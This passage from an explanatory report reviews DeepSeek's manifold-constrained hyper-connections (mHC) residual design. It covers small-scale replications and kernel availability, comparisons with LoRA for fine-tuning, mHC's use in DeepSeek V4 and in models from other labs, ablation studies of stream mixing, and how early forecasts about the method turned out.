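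Several developers and researchers have tried mHC at small scale. A developer known as tokenbender published a version for nanoGPT, a compact program for training GPT-style models, which Yang and Gao also used. In *go-mHC*, Dandachi and Diggs-Galligan (2026) proposed another replacement for the Sinkhorn-Knopp rounds and trained a 30M-parameter model with several kinds of hyper-connections on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) trained a 781M model with mHC on about 3.2 billion tokens to study what the separate streams do.

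At Firat University in Turkey, Mutlu, Doğan and Tuncer (2026), in *mHC-SSM*, put mHC into a state space model, a type of language model that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. They worked in ordinary PyTorch without special kernels, as a small company might:

| Version | Loss on held-out text | Tokens per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stream | 6.351 | 1,026 | 2,365 MB |
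| mHC | 6.245 | 965 | 2,568 MB |
| mHC with extra adapters for each stream | 6.135 | 939 | 3,092 MB |

mHC lowered the loss, slowed processing by 6% and used 9% more memory. That seems to contradict the warning that mHC runs slowly without custom kernels, but Mutlu and colleagues used a simpler version. Their mixing weights are the same for every token, so the program runs the Sinkhorn-Knopp rounds once per layer instead of once per token per layer. The models were also far too weak to be useful. A loss of 6.245 means that the model was about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 515 equally likely ones.

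The extra memory is a small correction to Gülen, who wrote that mHC sidesteps HC's memory problems.

These experiments show that a student or a hobbyist can train with mHC, but they were run by researchers and enthusiasts, and none produced a model for sale. The much larger outside runs, at 18B and 28B, involved Xiaohongshu, which is not a small company. There is little public evidence yet that the small commercial developers Think had in mind have used mHC, though a start-up may have done so without publishing anything.

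### Skills and kernels

In January 2026, a small team that wanted DeepSeek's version of mHC had to write its own kernels. MEXC reported that Guo Song doubted whether smaller research institutions could manage this, and his doubts were reasonable at the time. Myakala (2026) likewise told software developers in *DeepSeek’s mHC* that infrastructure was "the other half of the story".

DeepSeek then released its own kernels in a library called TileKernels. HubLens' *TileKernels* (2026) has a copy of the project's description dated 23 April, so the library was public by then. It includes kernels for the Sinkhorn-Knopp step and for mixing the streams, and its MIT licence lets companies use it commercially for free, according to PyPI's *Tile Kernels*. The release is good evidence for Hay's point about openness, and it removes much of the difficulty Guo described.

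The free kernels in TileKernels remove only some of the difficulty, because they don't run on much of the cheaper hardware that small teams are likely to own. Among Nvidia chips, they need the H100's generation or the data-centre Blackwell generation that followed, which rules out the older A100s that Yang and Gao used, as well as the RTX 4090. A team can rent newer chips, though. According to CodeKK's *TileKernels*, DeepSeek added support for Huawei's Ascend 950 on 30 September, which may matter more to small companies in China.

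The first release also included a ready-made mHC layer that developers could train directly. The later description lists such a layer only for Engram, DeepSeek's memory technique. The individual mHC kernels are still there, but a developer using the newer version may have to connect them into a training program and check that the gradients are correct. That requires someone who understands both the model and the chip.

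A small model that fits on one chip doesn't need DeepSeek's schedule for passing four streams between groups of chips. But memory traffic becomes a bigger problem, because it grows in proportion to the width of a stream, whereas most of the arithmetic grows with the square of the width. Other things being equal, halving the width roughly doubles the time mHC adds relative to the rest of the work. The *Ablate and Rescue* model, at 1,280 numbers per stream, is half as wide as DeepSeek's 27B model. The overhead for small models is therefore probably higher than DeepSeek's 6.7%, even with good kernels.

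### Adapting an existing model

A company can avoid pretraining by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on the company's own examples. Cheaper pretraining doesn't directly save such a company money, because someone else has already paid for the pretraining. But researchers at the University of Amsterdam wondered whether mHC could itself be a fine-tuning method.

In July 2026 Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, took OLMo 2, an open model, and froze all its parameters. They wrapped each sublayer in an mHC module and trained only the weights that read from the streams, mix them and write back to them. The new weights started close to the model's original behaviour, so that training began from what it had already learned. With four streams, the 1B model gave these results on held-out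 examples:

| Version | Trained parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 2.00 |
| mHC, same weights for every token | 772 | 1.79 |
| mHC, weights calculated for each token | 6.55 million | 1.39 |
| KromHC, weights calculated for each token | 3.41 million | 1.35 |
| The same, without mixing between streams | 2.36 million | 1.33 |

These 772 numbers have a remarkably large effect in a model with a billion parameters. The last row is less favorable to mHC, because the best version doesn't mix the streams and so doesn't need the doubly stochastic matrix that DeepSeek designed. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that learning to mix the streams may disturb how the frozen model passes its features along. In pretraining, the layers can adjust to the mixing as they learn.

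A company choosing a fine-tuning method would compare this with LoRA, a standard technique that leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to them. Used alone, mHC did not beat LoRA. On the 1B model, adding 1,280 mHC parameters to LoRA lowered the loss from 1.282 to 1.214. On the 7B model, replacing a small part of LoRA with mHC made almost no difference to the loss (0.980 against 0.981). The combinations didn't reliably improve benchmark scores.

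Although mHC has few parameters to train, going from two streams to four on the 7B model increased training time from 37.8 to 48.8 hours and the chips' energy use from 19.5 to 23.7 kilowatt-hours. With LoRA, training 14 times as many parameters added only about two hours to a run of 58. The mHC and LoRA runs used different chips, so their total times aren't comparable. A company can also merge LoRA's correction into the original model and run it at normal speed afterwards, while the mHC streams require extra computation every time the model runs.

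Oldenburg and colleagues tested only one family of models on one dataset, and they think their plain PyTorch code overstates the overhead. Better kernels could narrow the gap, but for now a small company that wants to adapt a model has little reason to choose mHC over LoRA.

### Running a downloaded model

Many companies have found it easier to use existing open-weight models than to train their own. In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published an investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, reported for The Record that the investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory.

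Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the US, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operations, and neither company had paid the models' developers.

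These aren't small companies, but the attraction should be at least as strong for a small one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed adoption to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier. Airbnb has the kind of access that Think described, a powerful model fitted to its own business, without pretraining one itself. Open weights made this possible. mHC doesn't seem to have contributed, at least in the case of Qwen, which is not a DeepSeek model.

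mHC could still help smaller companies indirectly, and this is a better argument than the one about cheaper pretraining. DeepSeek used mHC in V4 and released the weights, so other companies can use the model without paying to pretrain it. They don't need to write kernels for mHC either, because vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, includes its own. If mHC also led to better small models that run on modest hardware, as Techzine forecast, companies that can't afford large servers would benefit too.

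How much smaller companies gain depends on how much of a model's quality comes from mHC, which is hard to isolate because so much else changes between models. It also depends on developers continuing to give their models away. The House Homeland Security Committee argued that China's open-weight releases are a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and that "the monetization phase has begun". The committee has its own reasons for alarm, but companies do come to depend on these models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months. A company can keep running the weights it has already downloaded, but it can't control whether the next version will be free, and a method that cuts the cost of a multimillion-dollar training run by a fifth won't let it build its own model instead.

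## How mHC performed in DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek released V4, its first model with mHC, in late April 2026, less than four months after posting the paper. According to LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026), developers could run V4 in the open-source program SGLang from launch day and train it further in another, Miles. V4 gave the method a much harder test than DeepSeek's experiments had:

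| | Largest model in the mHC paper | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 27B | 284B | 1.6T |
| Parameters used per token | 4.1B | 13B | 49B |
| Layers | 30 | 43 | 61 |
| Training tokens | 262 billion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Residual streams | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sinkhorn-Knopp rounds | 20 | 20 | 20 |

DeepSeek kept the same number of streams and rounds in V4-Pro, although it has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the 27B model and was trained on about 125 times as many tokens. Guo Song had wondered in January whether mHC would work in frontier models, and V4-Pro shows that a model of that size can be trained with it. Some constraint on the mixing also matters more in such a deep model, because the gain compounds with each sublayer. At the growth rate that produces a gain of 3,000 over the 60 sublayers of DeepSeek's HC model, the gain over V4-Pro's 122 sublayers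 would be about 12 million.

### Overhead and stability

*DeepSeek-V4* gives the same 6.7% overhead as the mHC paper, but clarifies that this is a percentage of the pipeline stage in which chips overlap their calculations with communication. The overhead for a whole training run could therefore be a little different. The report refers readers to the mHC paper for details, and DeepSeek may have reused the number instead of measuring it again on V4.

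DeepSeek's account of V4's architecture and pretraining doesn't include an ablation of mHC, which would compare the model with the same model trained without it. At full size, this would have meant paying to train a second V4. The evidence that mHC improves models therefore still comes from models much smaller than V4.

V4 still had repeated loss spikes during training, even with mHC, and going back to a saved copy of the model helped only until the next spike. DeepSeek's engineers traced the spikes to abnormally large values, or outliers, in the MoE layers. Routing, the step that chooses which small networks process each token, seemed to make the outliers worse.

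The engineers found two remedies. One caps certain values inside the MoE layers. The other, Anticipatory Routing, uses a slightly older copy of the model's parameters to choose the networks. It slows training by about 20% while it is on, so DeepSeek's system turned it on only after a spike and later turned it off. Neither remedy changes the residual streams. mHC removes an instability that HC introduced, but a model with more than a trillion parameters can become unstable in other ways.

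### The other changes in V4

V4 also needed little computation to run for its size, mainly because of its new attention layers. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. V4 compresses the earlier tokens first. Some of its attention layers keep one entry for every four tokens and attend only to the most relevant entries, while others keep one for every 128 tokens and attend to them all.

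With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro does 27% as much computation per token as DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 and needs 10% as much memory to store the context. These reductions come from the new attention mechanism and from storing numbers at lower precision. mHC adds a little computation and doesn't shrink the stored context, so it can't be the reason for a low price.

V4's quality has several possible causes too. DeepSeek switched most of the parameters to Muon, a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates), and credits it with faster and more stable training. It also expanded and improved the training data. In the technical notes *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train*, jianyuh (2026) observed that V4 keeps V3's backbone but replaces "nearly every load-bearing component above it".

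DeepSeek's next model shows how much these other factors can matter. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash comes close to the base version of V4-Pro on most benchmarks with a third of the parameters. Both models use mHC, so it can't explain the gain in efficiency. The paper attributes much of the improvement to better training data.

### What V4-Flash does with four streams

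Outsiders could examine what mHC had learned because DeepSeek published V4's weights. For *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, the Huawei researchers ran 512 passages of web text through V4-Flash and recorded the mixing weights at all 86 sublayers.

They first measured how widely each sublayer spread its reading and writing. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the weight that go to the four streams, the effective number of streams is

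1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²)

The measure is 4 when the four streams have equal shares and 1 when a single stream has all the weight. The researchers found an average of 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing, close to the value of about 1.9 that shares of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% would give.

In V4-Flash, about nine in ten tokens within a passage had the same dominant stream at a given sublayer. The dominant stream depended mainly on depth. Two streams were the main source for 32 of the 44 sublayers in the first half of the model, and the other two for 36 of the 42 in the second half. At 38% of sublayers, the model read mainly from one stream and wrote mainly to another. Earlier work on small HC models had found a single dominant stream throughout, so V4-Flash makes better use of its streams than those models did.

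The mixing between streams was weaker. In layers 0 to 21, each stream took on average about 9% of its content from the other three when it passed through a mixing table. In layers 22 to 42, it took less than 2%. Even at a steady 1.8% per sublayer, though, the last 42 sublayers would together replace about half of what a stream carried into them.

To test whether the model depended on this mixing, the researchers removed parts of it without retraining. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. They also averaged the model's scores on six benchmarks covering science, common sense, general knowledge and mathematics.

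| Change to the finished model | Perplexity | Six-task average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.16 | 84.22 |
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 11.37 | 84.26 |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | 15.78 | Not reported |
| No mixing in any layer | 15.88 | 80.94 |
| Mixing in layers 0–21 fixed at its average | 11.18 | 83.98 |
| Each sublayer reads from three streams | 11.42 | 83.84 |
| Each sublayer reads from two streams | 12.51 | 81.30 |
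| Each sublayer writes to three streams | 11.46 | 84.17 |
| Each sublayer writes to two streams | 12.72 | 77.63 |

V4-Flash did as well as before on the six tasks when mixing was removed from its late layers. Removing all mixing lowered its score by 3.28 points and raised its perplexity by 42.3%, nearly all of it because of the early layers. But perplexity rose by only 0.2% when the researchers replaced the new table that each early sublayer produced for every token with one fixed table, the average of those it normally produced. V4-Flash could probably skip most of its Sinkhorn-Knopp calculations when answering users, with little loss in performance.

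The model needs more than two streams, even though a typical sublayer effectively uses about two. When each sublayer could write only to its two strongest streams, the score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 95.8 to 58.2, while the score on MMLU, a knowledge test, didn't change. The weaker streams evidently matter for working through a problem in steps.

mHC gave V4-Flash more flexibility than it used. The four streams seem justified, but there seems to be little reason to calculate a separate mixing table for every token at every sublayer.

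The results are much less informative about training. A 42.3% rise in perplexity is a rise of about 0.35 in the loss. That is some 17 times the gap in DeepSeek's 27B experiment between mHC and an ordinary model, which has no streams to mix. V4-Flash's perplexity rose so much because the rest of the model had learned to depend on the early mixing, and a model trained without that mixing would have learned to work differently.

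Mixing that a finished model can do without might still have helped it earlier in training. "Almost unchanged" also describes the benchmark scores better than the perplexity. Removing the late mixing raised perplexity by 1.9%, which corresponds to an increase in loss of about 0.019, nearly as large as mHC's whole advantage in the 27B experiment. The Huawei researchers also couldn't tell why the late mixing had faded. The model may have had little use for it, or the Sinkhorn-Knopp step may have passed on too weak a gradient for the model to learn it. Determining which would require records from the training run.

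### Training without the mixing

Alibaba's Qwen team tested the question directly by training models from scratch. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the team compared four versions of a 25B MoE model, each trained on 560 billion tokens:

| Residual design | Training loss | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connection | 1.617 | 50.9 |
| mHC, same weights for every token | 1.596 | 52.5 |
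| mHC, weights calculated for each token | 1.594 | 54.5 |
| Gated Residual | 1.590 | 54.7 |

These results are good independent support for the mHC paper. mHC lowered the loss by 0.023, compared with DeepSeek's 0.021, and raised the average score by 3.6 points. Loss alone can mislead, because calculating the weights for each token lowered the loss by only 0.002 but added two points to the average score.

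The Qwen team's own design, Gated Residual, did slightly better than mHC without any mixing between streams. It keeps four streams but reads from them with a separate weight for every number in a stream, instead of one weight for the whole stream. Because Gated Residual changes both the mixing and the reading, the table can't isolate the effect of the mixing. The team separately found that once reading and writing were flexible enough, adding the mixing back brought no significant improvement. It chose Gated Residual for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125B-parameter model.

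DeepSeek's early tests had suggested the opposite, that the learned mixing produced most of HC's gain. This may be partly because DeepSeek added the mixing first and the learned reading and writing afterwards. If all three do partly the same job, whichever is added first seems to produce most of the gain.

Tencent reached a similar conclusion to the Qwen team. Willison's *Introducing Hy4 Preview* (2026) dates the company's Hy4 preview to 29 August. The model has 770B parameters and four streams. According to Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*, it uses "identity Hyper-Connections" (iHC), in which the streams never mix directly. On the model's page, a user named gl12b asked why Tencent had preferred iHC to mHC (*关于你的deepseek mHC可能不需要"m*). The developers replied that the two had been about equal in performance and stability in their experiments, and that iHC was simpler.

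Mathematically, iHC is a special case of mHC. Its mixing table, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else, is doubly stochastic, so the gain is exactly 1 at any depth without mHC's 20 rounds of normalization. Within a year of DeepSeek making HC's mixing safe, two large labs had found that they could leave the mixing out.

### mHC outside DeepSeek

At least two other companies have used mHC itself in a major model. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) reported that Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, released GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August. The model has 320B parameters and uses 18B per token. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* lists mHC as part of the model's architecture. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, Raschka described its residual path as the same style as V4's, with four parallel streams.

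The other company is Motif Technologies, whose *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 314B parameters, trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. The doubly stochastic constraint doesn't cover mHC's post weights, which can be as high as 2, so a sublayer's output can enter a stream at up to twice its original size. Repeated over Motif 3's 53 layers, this amplification produced abnormally large values, so the engineers gradually lowered the upper limit from 2 to 1 during pretraining.

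DeepSeek kept the limit of 2 in V4. It traced V4's outliers to the MoE layers and their routing. It is unclear whether the post weights also contributed.

Lian Jye Su of Omdia predicted in January that rival labs would develop their own versions of mHC, and some did. Motif modified the method, while Tencent and Alibaba kept the wider stream but dropped the mixing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their models' architecture for outsiders to know whether they use anything similar.

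### Single-pass mHC and DeepCrossAttention

DeepSeek has kept mHC's mixing between streams. V4.1-Flash still uses four streams and 20 Sinkhorn-Knopp rounds, but DeepSeek's engineers reordered the computation to reduce memory traffic.

At the start of each sublayer in V4, the chip updates the four streams, calculates the new weights from them, and then uses the pre weights to blend the streams into the sublayer's input. It can't start blending until it has calculated the weights, which requires going through all four streams. By then it has to read the streams from memory again.

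Single-Pass mHC avoids the wait by using pre weights from one sublayer earlier. With the symbols from the original update, it becomes

new x = R·x + W·F(P′·x)

where P′ is the pre mapping that the model calculated at the previous sublayer. The chip can now take a small piece of the streams, do all three steps on it, and move on to the next piece. If C is the width of one stream, this cuts memory traffic from 20C to 10C per sublayer, including the normalisation before each sublayer. DeepSeek's researchers found that using the slightly older weights made a negligible difference to performance.

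This improvement makes the finished model cheaper to run but not to pretrain, because DeepSeek uses the combined kernel only in deployment and kept the separate kernels for pretraining. In January, almost all the commentary on mHC's cost was about training.

The researchers also report that they trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens "with no instability". V4 had loss spikes, so this was a clear improvement. But V4 also used mHC, so the improvement probably came from other changes.

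In November, Google Research's *Supercharging transformer residual connections* presented DeepCrossAttention, which lets each layer vary how it combines the outputs of earlier layers instead of simply adding them. This makes it closer to Moonshot's Attention Residuals than to mHC. Google's researchers say models can reach the same quality up to three times faster, with almost no extra parameters.

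The "up to" figure is a best case and isn't comparable with the average compute saving of about 1.3 times that Qin and colleagues measured for mHC. Google's team also presented DeepCrossAttention at ICML in 2025, before mHC appeared, but Google's decision to publicise it more than a year later suggests that interest in the subject has lasted.

### The January forecasts

DeepSeek's next model used mHC, as Su had predicted. Many observers had expected the model at the Spring Festival, but it arrived about two months later. Engram, the memory technique that DeepSeek published in January, took longer, appearing in V4.1-Flash. Both cases support Florian Brand's view that DeepSeek's papers show what is coming in its models but not when it will arrive.

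As Wei Sun had expected, DeepSeek called the model V4, not R2. It also didn't make reasoning a separate model. V4-Pro-Max, the strongest version for reasoning, is V4-Pro with the reasoning effort turned up.

Techzine had said that R2 might suddenly take the lead, and analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence had said it could upend the industry again. But after comparing V4-Pro-Max with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests, DeepSeek's researchers called it the best open model and put it three to six months behind the most advanced systems. That assessment was closer to the forecast of Zhang Ruiwang, who had not expected DeepSeek to stun the world a second time.

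IBM's podcast discussed V4 on 1 May, with Kaoutar El Maghraoui again on the panel. IBM Technology's (2026) description of the episode said V4 was "rewriting inference economics" by activating only 3% of its parameters, and didn't mention mHC. In January the podcast had featured mHC as a smarter way to train models, but V4's selling point in May was the cost of running it, which depends far more on its MoE design and attention than on mHC. Raschka discussed mHC in his review of recent architectures and called its reported gains "modest (but consistent)", a more reserved assessment than Sun's "striking breakthrough".

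Techzine had also forecast market volatility, along with new doubts about the expansion of AI computing. V4 didn't stop that expansion, as the largest American companies' spending plans in October showed. Share prices may have moved in the days around the launch, but V4 included so many changes that investors would have had little reason to single out mHC.

The forecast of high-quality models on local devices has come true only for people with very expensive devices. V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, has 284B parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 142 gigabytes, far more than a phone or an ordinary laptop can hold. GLM-5.3-Flash would need about 160 gigabytes, and Raschka joked that it might justify buying a Mac Studio with 256 or 512 gigabytes of memory. Running such a model on a desktop computer is an achievement, but it depends mostly on low-precision storage and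 MoE. DeepSeek's small models are also getting bigger. V4.1-Flash has 552B parameters in its main network, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash, and another 196B in Engram.
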